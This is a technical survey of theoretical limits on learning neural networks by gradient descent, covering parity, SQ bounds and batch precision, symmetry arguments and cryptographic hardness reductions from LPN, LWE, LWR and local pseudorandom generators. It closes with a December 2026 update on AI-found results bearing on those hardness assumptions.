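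### What one example's gradient reveals

Suppose a predictor outputs a constant w₀ plus a weighted sum of the input bits, with w₀ and all the weights starting at zero. On a single example with label y, the squared loss has slope −2y for w₀ and −2y·xᵢ for the weight on bit i. In the earlier example, the input is 1011 and the hidden bits are 1, 3 and 4. Written as signs, the input is (−1, +1, −1, −1), and its label is −1. The slope for w₀ is therefore 2, and the other slopes are −2, 2, −2 and −2. The sign of the slope for w₀ determines the label, and dividing the other four slopes by the slope for w₀ gives the whole input.

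A single gradient can contain a complete labelled example, which gives an exact equation about the hidden subset, but each component of that gradient is zero when averaged over all inputs.

An ordinary network adds successive gradients into the same weights, which mixes the equations together. A proof that SGD fails has to show that the network cannot keep the equations separate.

### A network that uses its weights as memory

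In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon prove that if some algorithm learns a class of functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then SGD, using one example per step, can train some polynomial-size network to almost the same accuracy. They construct this network with starting weights that depend on the algorithm but not on the target function.

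The network acts as a computer, and SGD writes to its memory. Each unit applies an unusual activation function to its total input z. The function equals z³ for z between −1 and 1, 2 for z above 3/2, and −2 for z below −3/2. Where the function is constant, its slope is zero, so gradient descent does not change the unit's incoming weights.

That makes it possible to build logic circuits that training cannot damage. Let 2 stand for true and −2 for false. A unit that adds two such inputs and subtracts 2 computes AND, because its total is 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. A unit that adds 2 instead of subtracting it computes OR, and all the totals for both units lie on the flat parts.

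Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight. Two paths lead from that weight to the output, one for when the network outputs +1 and one for when it outputs −1, and the circuit can shut either path. While both are shut, the loss does not depend on the weight, so the bit does not change. If the circuit opens the path for the network's current output and that output is wrong, one step at the chosen learning rate multiplies the weight by −1, which flips the bit.

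If the output is right, however, the loss is zero and the gradient vanishes, so the network can't store anything. Abbe and Sandon avoid this problem by having the network guess the label at random while it is still learning, then output the opposite. If the guess is correct, the output is wrong, and the gradient writes the example and its label into memory. Otherwise, nothing changes. The network skips half the examples this way, but because the skips are random, the stored examples are still a fair sample.

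To learn parities of n bits, the network stores examples until it has n independent ones. This takes n(n + 1) bits of memory and a small counter. For n = 100 that is 10,100 bits, which the network fills after about 200 examples. It can then write any new input as a sum, modulo 2, of stored inputs and output the corresponding sum of their labels, so SGD is in effect running Gaussian elimination.

Averaging over large batches destroys this ability. Abbe and Sandon bound the accuracy of noisy gradient descent with b fresh examples per step. For a random parity among N candidates, it is at most

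1/2 + (J/σ) × (1/b + 1/N)^(1/4),

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and J adds up the sizes of the steps that training would take on random labels. The term 1/b is there because two unrelated parities can agree by chance on a small batch. On a single input they either agree completely or disagree completely. With b = 1 the bound is usually empty, while with very large b only the tiny 1/N remains.

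A sharper theorem covers all parities of n bits when gradients are averaged over the whole input distribution. For large n, no polynomial-size network can beat guessing by more than 2^(−n/10) if training takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps and adds noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10) to the gradients. This holds even if the learning rate and the range of the gradients are as large as 2^(n/10). Such small noise matters because averaging makes the signal in the gradients even smaller. The same noise in the labels would be harmless, since they could be rounded before Gaussian elimination.

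The construction for SGD tolerates errors of up to 1/(n²t) in each weight at each step, where t is the number of examples. Abbe and Sandon prove that larger noise in the starting weights and the updates stops SGD from learning parities if the loss changes smoothly with the weights. SGD also cannot learn parities within 2^(n/24) steps if each weight holds on the order of log n bits and each step changes far fewer than n/log n weights.

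### Batch size and precision

Furman and colleagues leave SGD out of their definition of gradient descent for ease of argument, adding that problems hard for SQ learners are also hard for SGD at moderate batch sizes. How large the batch must be depends on the precision of the gradient. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, clip each slope to lie between −1 and 1 and round it to a multiple of ρ. With b fresh examples per step, they find two thresholds:

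- If bρ < 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples.
- If bρ² exceeds a constant times log(TP/δ), SGD with P weights and T steps can do no more than an SQ learner that makes TP queries with tolerance ρ/8, apart from an additional error of δ.

SGD can imitate an SQ learner at any batch size, given a suitable network and enough precision. What it can do between the two thresholds is unknown, and the range is wide:

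| Bits of precision | Matches general learning for batches below | Value of 1/ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 128 | 1 million |
| 16 | 8,192 | 4.3 billion |
| 24 | 2.1 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The batch size at which SGD reduces to SQ learning is the value in the last column multiplied by a logarithm and an unspecified constant. With a million weights, a million steps and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 32.

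The first threshold reflects how much one example contributes to an average. If the network computes a yes-or-no answer for each example in a batch of 100, each "yes" adds 0.01 to the average. If the error in the average is well below 0.01, rounding recovers the exact number of "yes" answers.

Exact counts are enough to extract single examples. The learner first queries how many examples in the batch have label 1. If 52 of 100 do, it picks label 1 with probability 52%, draws a fresh batch, and queries how many examples have the chosen label and a first bit of 1. It extends the pattern in this way, choosing each new bit in proportion to the counts. If the bits are uniformly random, a pattern of about seven bits matches only one example in a typical batch. Once exactly one example matches, the counts give its remaining bits. Abbe and colleagues prove that the extracted example has the same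 distribution as an ordinary random example, so any learning algorithm can use it.

The designer chooses the model, so they can build one whose gradient gives the answers to such questions. Let labels be 0 or 1, let q(x) be the answer to a question about the input x, and let the model output 1 − w·q(x), with w starting at 0. The model initially predicts 1 for every input, so only examples labelled 0 contribute to the gradient. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 1, a single step sets w to the sum of q(x) over the examples labelled 0, divided by the batch size. The rest of the network can then use this value to determine the next question.

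Beyond the second threshold, the average over a batch differs from the average over all inputs by much less than ρ, so rounding hides the difference. The batch then provides no information that an SQ oracle would not.

Full-batch training on a fixed set of M examples can also imitate any algorithm that uses M examples, if ρ < 1/(8M). Gaussian elimination needs about 110 examples for 100 bits, so some network could learn a 100-bit parity by full-batch gradient descent with only ten bits of precision. Full gradients fail when limited precision is combined with a very large sample or the entire distribution. For fixed samples the known limit is much looser, because the sample size beyond which only SQ learning is possible grows in proportion to TP rather than to its logarithm.

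These results do not explain why deep learning works. Abbe and colleagues warn that their network and its starting weights look nothing like those used in practice today. The results also do not mean that one network can learn every learnable class. Any single function counts as learnable, so such a network would learn every efficiently computable function, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out.

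### Symmetry in ordinary networks

In Abbe and Sandon's network, every weight serves a specific function. An ordinary network starts from random weights that treat all the inputs alike, and *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) analyzes how this symmetry limits what the network can learn.

In a fully connected network, every input feeds every unit of the first layer. If the starting weights are drawn independently from a single distribution, renumbering the input bits does not affect training. Flipping the signs of some inputs also has no effect if the distribution is symmetric about zero, and rotating the input space has no effect if the weights are Gaussian. A network that can learn one target can therefore learn any other target obtained by applying these transformations to the inputs, provided that they leave the input distribution unchanged.

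Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure the variety of these targets by their alignment, C. It is the largest average squared correlation that any one function of mean square 1 can have with all of them. For a k-bit parity, renumbering produces all N parities of that size, and C = 1/N by Bessel's inequality. The chance that T steps of noisy gradient descent lower the squared loss by at least ε is then at most

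(ηR / 2σ) × √(T·C) + C/ε,

where η is the learning rate, R is the limit on the size of the network's gradient, and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. With n = 100, k = 10 and ηR/σ = 10, a million steps succeed with probability of about 0.1% at most. The bound stays below one half until about 1.7 × 10¹¹ steps.

When inputs are random ±1 bits, noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network with symmetric starting weights can do noticeably better than always outputting zero only if the target correlates noticeably with a parity of very few bits or of nearly all of them. If such a correlation exists, some network with a single hidden layer can exploit it, so extra depth does not widen the range of targets for which this improvement is possible.

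Parities of nearly all the bits pass this test, which is consistent with *Learning High-Degree Parities* by Abbe and colleagues, where networks with random-sign starting weights learned such parities.

The bound on noisy gradient descent depends on the added noise, so Abbe and Boix-Adserà combine symmetry with a cryptographic assumption to deal with ordinary SGD. Their target is the sum of all the inputs, each +1 or −1, modulo 8, and the labels carry Gaussian noise. The function is easy to write down, and a network built to compute it would have no loss before training. But if a fully connected network with symmetric starting weights learned it, that network would also have to learn every version in which someone had secretly flipped the signs of some inputs.

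Suppose q inputs have flipped signs, and B of them were −1 beforehand. Flipping them changes the sum by −2q + 4B. Modulo 8, the term 4B is 0 if B is even and 4 if B is odd. The label is therefore the original sum minus 2q, plus 4 if the parity of the hidden subset is odd, all modulo 8. Anyone who knows q can use this formula to turn noisy examples of a hidden parity into noisy examples of the sum. A network that learned the sum from such examples would solve learning parity with noise, which cryptographers assume to be hard.

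The theorem covers SGD on single examples and extends to small batches and to repeated use of a fixed training set. It holds for networks of any depth and doesn't require noise in the gradients, but it does require noise in the labels, because Gaussian elimination solves the problem when the labels are noiseless. Shamir's earlier result of this kind required transforming the data first.

Real data rarely has these symmetries. For instance, shuffling the pixels of every photograph in a collection gives pictures unlike any of the originals. Abbe and Boix-Adserà leave open how far their results extend to data that is only approximately symmetric.

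### Weights that drift at random

Barzilai and Shamir prove bounds for unmodified SGD without a cryptographic assumption. Their targets depend on an n-dimensional input only through p hidden directions, where p is much smaller than n. The network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, and the later layers can take almost any form.

For a single unit with weights w, each SGD step adds a multiple of the current input, so after T steps

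w = starting weights − η(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T),

where a_t is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's total at step t. If the inputs were Gaussian and the a's were fixed numbers, w would follow a random walk with no preferred direction. The cosine of its angle to any hidden direction would typically be about 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000.

In real training, each a_t depends on the current input and its label, which is how information about the target reaches the weights. Barzilai and Shamir show that very little of this information reaches them on hard problems. While the weights are almost perpendicular to the hidden directions, the average gradient is tiny, so each step is nearly all noise and the weights stay almost perpendicular.

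A few unusually large steps could break this pattern, so the theorem includes a "gradient condition number", κ. It is the largest possible squared gradient with respect to the first-layer totals, divided by the smallest mean square of that gradient in any direction during training. If κ is moderate, a few large steps cannot dominate. For a single unit, the weights move a distance of about √(nT) times the typical a, while their movement along a hidden direction is at most about √T times the largest a. The cosine therefore stays below about √(κ/n).

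For m first-layer units, the corresponding limit on the alignment is √(κmp/n), up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the average gradient has size at most ψ when the alignment is at this limit, the alignment stays below the limit for about 1/ψ² steps. Over T steps, the noise adds up to a distance proportional to √T, while a constant gradient of size ψ adds up to one proportional to Tψ, so the gradient overtakes the noise only when T reaches about 1/ψ².

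The theorem assumes that the inputs have nearly constant length and no heavy tails, as is true of Gaussian inputs and random ±1 bits. The starting weights must be independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n, and the gradient with respect to the first-layer totals must be bounded. The learning rate must be below roughly 1/√(mn), and lower still for large κ. Finally, n must be much larger than (κm)².

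Barzilai and Shamir first apply this to a version of Shamir's periodic functions, sin(u·x), with Gaussian inputs and a hidden vector u of length √n. The network adds up the outputs of polynomially many hidden units, which may be ReLUs or sigmoids. For a learning rate of at most 1/n, SGD on the correlation loss makes almost no progress for exp(n^(1/3)) steps. This holds even if each hidden unit computes a sine, in which case a single unit with the right weights would match the target. The number of steps is only about 22,000 for n = 1,000 but about 10⁴³ for n = 1,000,000. The theorem holds only above some unspecified n.

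The other application gives a polynomial bound. If the simplest polynomials that correlate with the target have degree s, SGD needs roughly n^(s−1) examples, and at least about n. One such target is a smooth counterpart of a p-bit parity, the product of p smooth, bounded, mean-zero functions, each applied to a different hidden direction. Here s = p, so for p = 4 and n = 1,000 the bound is on the order of a billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result also covers deep networks if κ stays moderate, which is proved for networks with one hidden layer but is otherwise assumed.

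The proofs do not cover Abbe and Sandon's construction because the gradients of some of its units vanish during training, which makes κ infinite. It is an open question whether only such contrived networks have a large κ. The proofs also use only one example per step. Barzilai and Shamir expect larger batches to reduce the number of steps needed but not the total number of examples.

### Problems on which the SQ model predicts wrongly

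SGD also beats an SQ bound in a much simpler case than parity on a contrived network. In Barzilai and Shamir's example, the label is just one of the n input bits, and the learner has to find out which. With n = 1,000,000 and 30 random examples, the chance that any wrong bit matches every label is about 0.1%. SGD on a simple network with sparse connections also needs only on the order of log n steps.

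Now suppose an SQ learner can request the average of a whole vector of length at most 1, and the answer can be off by an error vector of length up to τ. Barzilai and Shamir prove that the learner needs at least τ²n/2 queries to identify the bit reliably. For n = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.1, that is 5,000 queries.

The natural query multiplies the label by the input and divides by √n to keep the length at 1. The average is then 1/√n in the right position and zero elsewhere, so an adversary can erase it with an error of length 1/√n. Sampling noise of the same total length would be spread over all million positions, so the value in the right position would still be clearly larger than the rest. The SQ prediction fails because it is based only on the length of the error, not on how the error is distributed across positions.

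Barzilai and Shamir collect similar cases from earlier work. One is estimating the average of random n × n matrices, where the error is the largest factor by which the difference between the estimate and the true average can stretch a vector. SQ bounds predict that this takes a number of samples polynomial in n, but on the order of log n are enough, and SGD can do the averaging. Another is finding a hidden direction in very noisy matrices, where the SQ prediction is about n² samples but gradient methods need only about n. In all these problems the SQ model overestimates the number of samples needed, so an SQ bound alone is weak evidence about how many SGD needs.

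### Trading width for precision and time

A hidden parity may also be easier to detect if the network's hidden units are more varied. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) measures this variety by "effective width". This is roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden units, so a thousand identical units have an effective width of 1.

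The analysis again uses an oracle that reports each slope with an error of up to τ, and assumes that the first layer stays unchanged if every reported slope is zero. For parities of k out of n bits, with k fixed, an adversarial oracle can report zero everywhere and prevent training from starting unless the effective width is at least about n^(k−1)·τ², up to logarithmic factors. This bound ignores the signs of the weights, and the proven bound that includes them is smaller by a factor of n. Once the hidden bits are known, only about k units are needed to compute the parity, however large n is.

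A matching construction shows how width can replace precision. Each hidden unit looks at a pool of s input bits, and its gradient can reveal a hidden bit if the pool contains the other k − 1. In a smaller pool each bit has more influence, so the signal is stronger, but more pools are needed to cover every combination. For k = 3 and n = 100, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Pool size | Signal | Units needed | Examples to detect the signal |
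|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 400 | 25 |

The number of units times the number of examples is 10,000, or n^(k−1), in every row. Singh and colleagues conjecture a similar trade-off between effective width and time in ordinary training.

They tested this on 3-bit parities with 5 to 11 inputs. Effective width, added up over all steps until the network learned, grew roughly as n², as predicted. With 10 inputs, increasing the width shortened the time needed to fit the training examples. Beyond a certain width, further increases stopped shortening the time needed to reach high accuracy on new inputs, and eventually lengthened it. Eleven bits have only 165 possible 3-bit subsets, so these experiments are weak evidence of how effective width grows at larger sizes. The measured widths are also upper bounds and may be well above the true values.

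The conversion from precision to examples assumes that the learner can average gradients while the hidden units stay fixed, but in SGD the hidden units change at every step. Singh and colleagues leave open whether SGD obeys this SQ-style trade-off or can do better by using individual examples.

### What each kind of bound rules out

| Kind of bound | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
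| SQ, with adversarial error | Success by any network from any start, if batches are large for the precision | Success with small batches or finer precision |
| Symmetry, with noise added to gradients | Success on a particular target from ordinary random starts | Success without added noise, or from a start that breaks the symmetry |
| Symmetry, with a cryptographic assumption | Success by unmodified SGD on certain noisy labels | Success on clean labels |
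| Random drift of the weights | Early progress by unmodified SGD on certain targets, with no unproven assumption about hardness | Success with very uneven gradients, or with a changed training procedure |

None of these theorems covers an ordinary experiment in which SGD, with batches of 128, 24 bits of precision and clean labels, trains a standard ReLU network on a random 10-bit parity of 100 bits. The batches would have to be more than ten thousand times larger to rule out success on every network. The symmetry bound would apply if the experimenter added noise to the gradients, and the cryptographic bound concerns noisy labels. Barzilai and Shamir's general theorem allows random bits as inputs, but they work out its consequences only for Gaussian inputs. Only Shoshani and Shamir's conjecture would cover this experiment.

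## Cryptographic proofs that no efficient algorithm can learn some small networks

Gaussian elimination can learn noiseless parities, so they are hard only for certain kinds of algorithm, including gradient descent. But no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some other small networks, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe. A better optimiser would not help with these networks if it still had only inputs and labels to learn from.

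Each proof is a reduction, a method for turning an efficient learner into an efficient attack on a cipher or on the mathematical problem behind it. If no such attack exists, then no efficient learner exists either.

### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the function's outputs from coin flips, even if the algorithm chooses the inputs.

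A modest network can compute such a function, because any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be turned into a network with one threshold unit per gate, and the key becomes part of the weights. About 140 examples are enough to determine a 128-bit key, since each one, as with parity, rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. The difficulty is finding the key among 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ candidates.

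An efficient learner that predicted the pseudorandom function with 90% accuracy could be used to tell the function from coin flips in polynomial time, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness. The test is to train the learner on labelled examples from an unknown source, then count its correct predictions on 1,000 new inputs. If the labels come from the function, it gets about 900 right. If they are coin flips, the training examples carry no information about the new labels, and it gets about 500 right. A learner with 51% accuracy leads to the same contradiction, but the test needs more inputs.

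In 1986 Goldreich and colleagues showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. It follows that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of some polynomial size. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) apply this result to a popular explanation of deep learning's success, that real-world functions are built from simple pieces that each depend on a few variables. They prove that every efficiently computable function has this structure. Pseudorandom functions therefore have it too, so the structure alone cannot make a function learnable.

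### Learning to decrypt

The circuits in that theorem can be complicated. Kearns and Valiant treated an eavesdropper as a learner in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* and found much simpler classes that are hard to learn.

In the RSA cipher, the public key consists of an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two secret primes. A sender encrypts x as the remainder of xᵉ after division by N. With N = 33 and e = 3, the messages 2, 5 and 7 become 8, 26 and 13. Anyone can produce such pairs and reverse them to get labelled examples of decryption, in which 8 maps to 2, 26 to 5 and 13 to 7. The owner of the key, who knows that 33 = 3 × 11, can work out that raising an encrypted message to the 7th power and again taking the remainder decrypts it. An eavesdropper who could learn this rule from examples would break the cipher.

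Decryption takes many multiplications, so Kearns and Valiant include the successive squares of the encrypted message in the input. Anyone can compute these squares. Decryption then only requires multiplying some of them together, which a network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can do. Kearns and Valiant conclude that a polynomial-time learner for such networks, for Boolean formulas or for finite automata could break RSA and factor a large class of numbers, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. This holds whatever form the learner's hypothesis takes, as long as it can be evaluated efficiently.

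### Parity with noisy labels

Label noise seems to make parity hard for every algorithm to learn. In learning parity with noise (LPN), random noise flips each label with a fixed probability, and the learner has to find the hidden subset of input bits. If that probability is a quarter, the small network that computes the parity would still match about three quarters of the labels.

Trying every subset takes about 2ⁿ steps. For a constant noise rate, the best known algorithm is the one that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003, which takes 2^O(n/log n) steps. Unlike Gaussian elimination, their algorithm adds up only a few noisy examples at a time, but it needs far more examples to choose from. With n = 100 and a quarter of the labels wrong, it could work as follows:

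1. Divide the 100 input positions into four blocks of 25.
2. Sort the examples into 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million groups according to their last block. In each group, add one example to all the others, modulo 2. The last 25 bits of every sum are now zero.
3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. Each remaining example is a sum of eight original ones and involves only the first 25 bits.
4. Compare all 2²⁵ subsets of the first block with these sums. A sum of eight labels is correct 50.2% of the time, so a few million sums are enough to identify the right subset.

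Repeating this for the other blocks reveals the whole subset. The procedure needs roughly 100 million examples, which is feasible, but that number rises steeply with n. For n = 1,000, the best division is about seven blocks of 143 bits, which requires about 10⁴³ groups.

Since the algorithm combines individual examples, SQ bounds do not apply to it. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman used it to learn noisy parities of the first log n · log log n bits in polynomial time, which no SQ algorithm can do.

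### Lattice problems and intersections of halfspaces

Learning with errors (LWE) extends LPN from bits to whole numbers modulo p. The learner sees random vectors a, each with a number b = a·s + a small error, modulo p, and has to find the secret vector s. In 2005 Oded Regev built a cipher on this problem. Take p = 17, s = (3, 5) and a = (4, 7), so that a·s = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. To send the bit 0, the sender transmits a and a number close to 13, such as 14. To send 1, the sender adds 8, about half of 17, to get 22, and transmits a and 5, which is 22 modulo 17. The receiver, who knows s, subtracts a·s = 13 and checks whether the result is closer to 0 or to 8. The public key is a list of noisy pairs (a, b), and a sender can encrypt without knowing s by adding up a random selection of them.

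Klivans and Sherstov's *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* uses Regev's ciphers to show that even a very simple kind of network is hard to learn. A halfspace is the set of inputs on which one threshold unit outputs 1. An intersection of halfspaces is a network that outputs 1 only if all its threshold units do.

Such a network cannot decrypt Regev's ciphers directly, because decryption includes parity as a special case, and an intersection of polynomially many halfspaces cannot compute parity. But a PAC learner must succeed on every distribution of inputs, so Klivans and Sherstov can choose one in which the input also lists products of pairs of the encrypted message's bits, which lets an intersection of halfspaces decrypt it. Adding irrelevant input bits then makes the network small relative to its input. The theorem covers intersections of n^ε halfspaces for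 any fixed ε above 0. For ε = 1/4, that is 10 halfspaces when n = 10,000, although the theorem concerns growth with n and does not guarantee hardness at any particular size.

The assumption is about lattices, regular grids of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of basis vectors. A polynomial-time learner could be used to find the shortest nonzero vector in any n-dimensional lattice where that vector is shorter than all non-parallel ones by a factor of about n^1.5. An algorithm that solves a noticeable fraction of such lattice problems can be turned into one that solves them all, so the assumption only requires some cases to be hard. A second version of the theorem assumes that related lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, which could break RSA if they were large enough. The results also cover polynomial-size networks with one hidden layer of majority gates and a majority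 gate as output.

It is unclear how few halfspaces are enough to make learning hard. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for learning even the intersection of two.

### Local pseudorandom generators

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, use a different assumption to prove hardness for networks with fewer hidden units. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from random bits. In a local generator, each output bit depends on only k seed bits, where k stays fixed as the seed grows. The positions of these bits are random and public, and the same rule computes every output bit from its k bits. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every s > 1, some rule securely stretches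 n bits to nˢ.

To turn this into a learning problem, Daniely and Vardi make the list of positions the input and hide the seed in the network's weights. Suppose the seed is 1011, k = 2 and the rule is XOR. (XOR alone is insecure, because Gaussian elimination recovers the seed, but it keeps the example short.) The input has a four-bit slice for each chosen position, with a 0 at that position, so positions 1 and 2 are encoded as 0111 and 1011. The seed's bits at those positions are 1 and 0, so the output should be XOR(1, 0) = 1.

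One ReLU can detect the pattern "first chosen bit 1, second chosen bit 0". The only 0 in the seed is at position 2, so the first slice must encode a different position, which means it has a 1 at position 2. The second slice must encode position 2, which means it has 1s at positions 1, 3 and 4. The unit adds these four input bits and subtracts 3, which gives 1 if all four are 1 and 0 otherwise. A second ReLU detects the pattern 0, 1, and the sum of the two units is the correct output. In general, 2ᵏ units are enough for any rule on k bits.

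A learner for such networks would predict new outputs of the generator from old ones, so it would fail the same coin-flip test as a learner for pseudorandom functions. Since 2ᵏ is fixed, the number of hidden units only has to grow without limit, however slowly, as n grows. The result covers arbitrary distributions of input bits.

The fixed number can still be enormous. A leading candidate for the rule takes the XOR of some number a of the seed bits and combines it with the majority vote of b others. To stretch n bits to n², this rule is conjectured to need a ≥ 10 and b > 72, so k is at least 83 and 2ᵏ is at least about 10²⁵. Daniely and Vardi have a smaller construction for this rule that adds products of input bits, as Klivans and Sherstov did. Under the conjecture, learning networks with q hidden units takes at least on the order of n^(q/21) steps. For q = 63 that is n³, which is slow but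 not impractical.

Daniely and Vardi also prove hardness for more natural input distributions, but with deeper networks. For Gaussian inputs or uniformly random bits, their networks have three layers of ReLUs and n^ε hidden units.

### Two hidden layers without noise

Another reduction extends the hardness from bits to Gaussian inputs. Given an example (x, y) of a hard function on n bits, it draws the magnitudes of n Gaussian numbers at random and sets the sign of each according to the matching bit of x. The resulting vector z is exactly Gaussian, and its signs encode x.

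A ReLU network could then compute the signs and apply the original function to them. Because its output is continuous, it has to replace the jump from 0 to 1 at zero with a steep ramp, which gives meaningless intermediate values for inputs very close to zero. Daniely and Vardi therefore subtract a penalty that is large whenever some input is on the ramp, and a final ReLU sets the output to 0 in those cases. Anyone can compute the new label, max(0, y − penalty), from y and z without knowing the secret, so a learner for the Gaussian problem would also solve the original one.

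This adds two layers to the original network. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) adds only one if the original function depends on a single whole number that takes few values, as parity does.

Applied to parity, the construction gives a lower bound for all SQ algorithms on noiseless ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Earlier bounds for noiseless real-valued labels covered only correlational queries. A result by Vempala and Wilmes suggested that nothing stronger was possible, because a few general queries identify the target if different functions in the class almost never give the same output. That result doesn't apply to the functions of Chen and colleagues because they all output 0 when an input is on the ramp. Gaussian elimination can still learn these networks from the signs of the inputs, using the examples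 that the penalty leaves unchanged.

To rule out every efficient algorithm, Chen and colleagues use learning with rounding (LWR) instead of parity. LWR is similar to LWE but has no random error. Each label is w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p levels. For example, if q = 16 and p = 4, a value of 11 becomes 11/16, which rounds to 0.75, the nearest quarter. Rounding hides information much as noise does, but it always gives the same label for the same input, so a network can compute the labels exactly.

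The theorem by Chen and colleagues covers polynomial-size networks with two hidden layers and moderate weights, learned from Gaussian inputs with noiseless labels. A polynomial-time learner for these networks would solve learning with rounding (LWR) in quasi-polynomial time (roughly n raised to a power of log n), which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than any known attack. Chen and colleagues have to assume that LWR is hard, because the known proofs that it is as hard as learning with errors require a limit on the number of examples, fixed in advance.

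Under the same assumption, networks with one hidden layer are provably hard to learn on uniformly random bits. With Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, nobody has proved hardness for one hidden layer or found a polynomial-time algorithm for the general case. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that if very small Gaussian noise is added to these labels, learning is hard if a continuous version of LWE is hard.

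| Result | Network | Inputs | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov | Intersection of n^ε threshold units | Worst-case distribution on bits | Lattice problems |
| Daniely and Vardi | One hidden layer, slowly growing number of ReLUs | Worst-case distribution on bits | Local pseudorandom generators |
| Daniely and Vardi | Three ReLU layers, n^ε hidden units | Gaussian or uniform bits | Local pseudorandom generators |
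| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers, polynomial size | Gaussian | LWR |
| Chen and colleagues | One hidden layer, polynomial size | Uniform bits | LWR |
| *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* | One hidden layer, polynomial size, slightly noisy labels | Gaussian | Continuous LWE |

An efficient algorithm can learn any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs if it can choose its own inputs. But Chen and colleagues show that networks above some fixed depth remain hard to learn even then, provided LWE is hard, because pseudorandom functions are secure against chosen inputs.

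### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, a learner could efficiently find the smallest circuit that fits its examples, and a small circuit that fits enough examples predicts new ones well. All the hardness results above therefore require P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply any of them.

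P ≠ NP is not known to be enough for cryptography, partly because it guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard. Cryptography needs instances that are hard on average and that someone can generate together with their solutions. An NP problem might be hard only on rare inputs that nobody knows how to find.

A learner may return any hypothesis that predicts well, but proofs based on NP-hardness usually show only that it is hard to find a hypothesis of a prescribed form. Kearns and Valiant give the example of formulas made of two AND-clauses joined by an OR. Finding such a formula that fits the data is NP-hard, yet a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the same functions by writing its hypothesis in another form. Daniely and Vardi consider it unlikely that anyone can use standard complexity assumptions to prove hardness for learners free to return any hypothesis without a dramatic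 breakthrough.

The lattice problems behind these results may not be NP-hard. Klivans and Sherstov point out that once the approximation factor reaches about √n, NP-hardness of some of these problems would have consequences that most complexity theorists reject. Their theorem uses a factor of about n^1.5, which makes the problems even easier.

### The assumptions in December 2026

AI systems refuted several long-standing hardness assumptions in the autumn of 2026. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof, first found by an internal Anthropic model, that refuted two of them. These were that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers requires about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points requires about n³. The proof lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Both problems were already solvable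 in polynomial time, so the faster algorithms don't directly affect the learning results.

Later that month, OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) steps. It works for any fixed number of variables per clause, so it can also be used to find the seed of a local pseudorandom generator, where each output bit restricts only k seed bits. But Daniely and Vardi's assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and this one is much slower. For LPN, the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman already has a better exponent, n/log n.

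LWE has faced the most direct attacks. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves some versions that have either very small errors or a modulus p that grows faster than any polynomial. The algorithm takes 2^Θ(n/log log n) steps, which is also far from polynomial time.

In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by an internal version of its model Claude, for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two variants of LWE with additional algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. The algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time when one of the parameters is fixed. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that the two variants can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. The attack is not practical because it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the weakest settings of current standards, as Martin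 (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

The learning results above use LWE without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better classical or quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for these systems. The panel takes this as meaningful evidence for their security.

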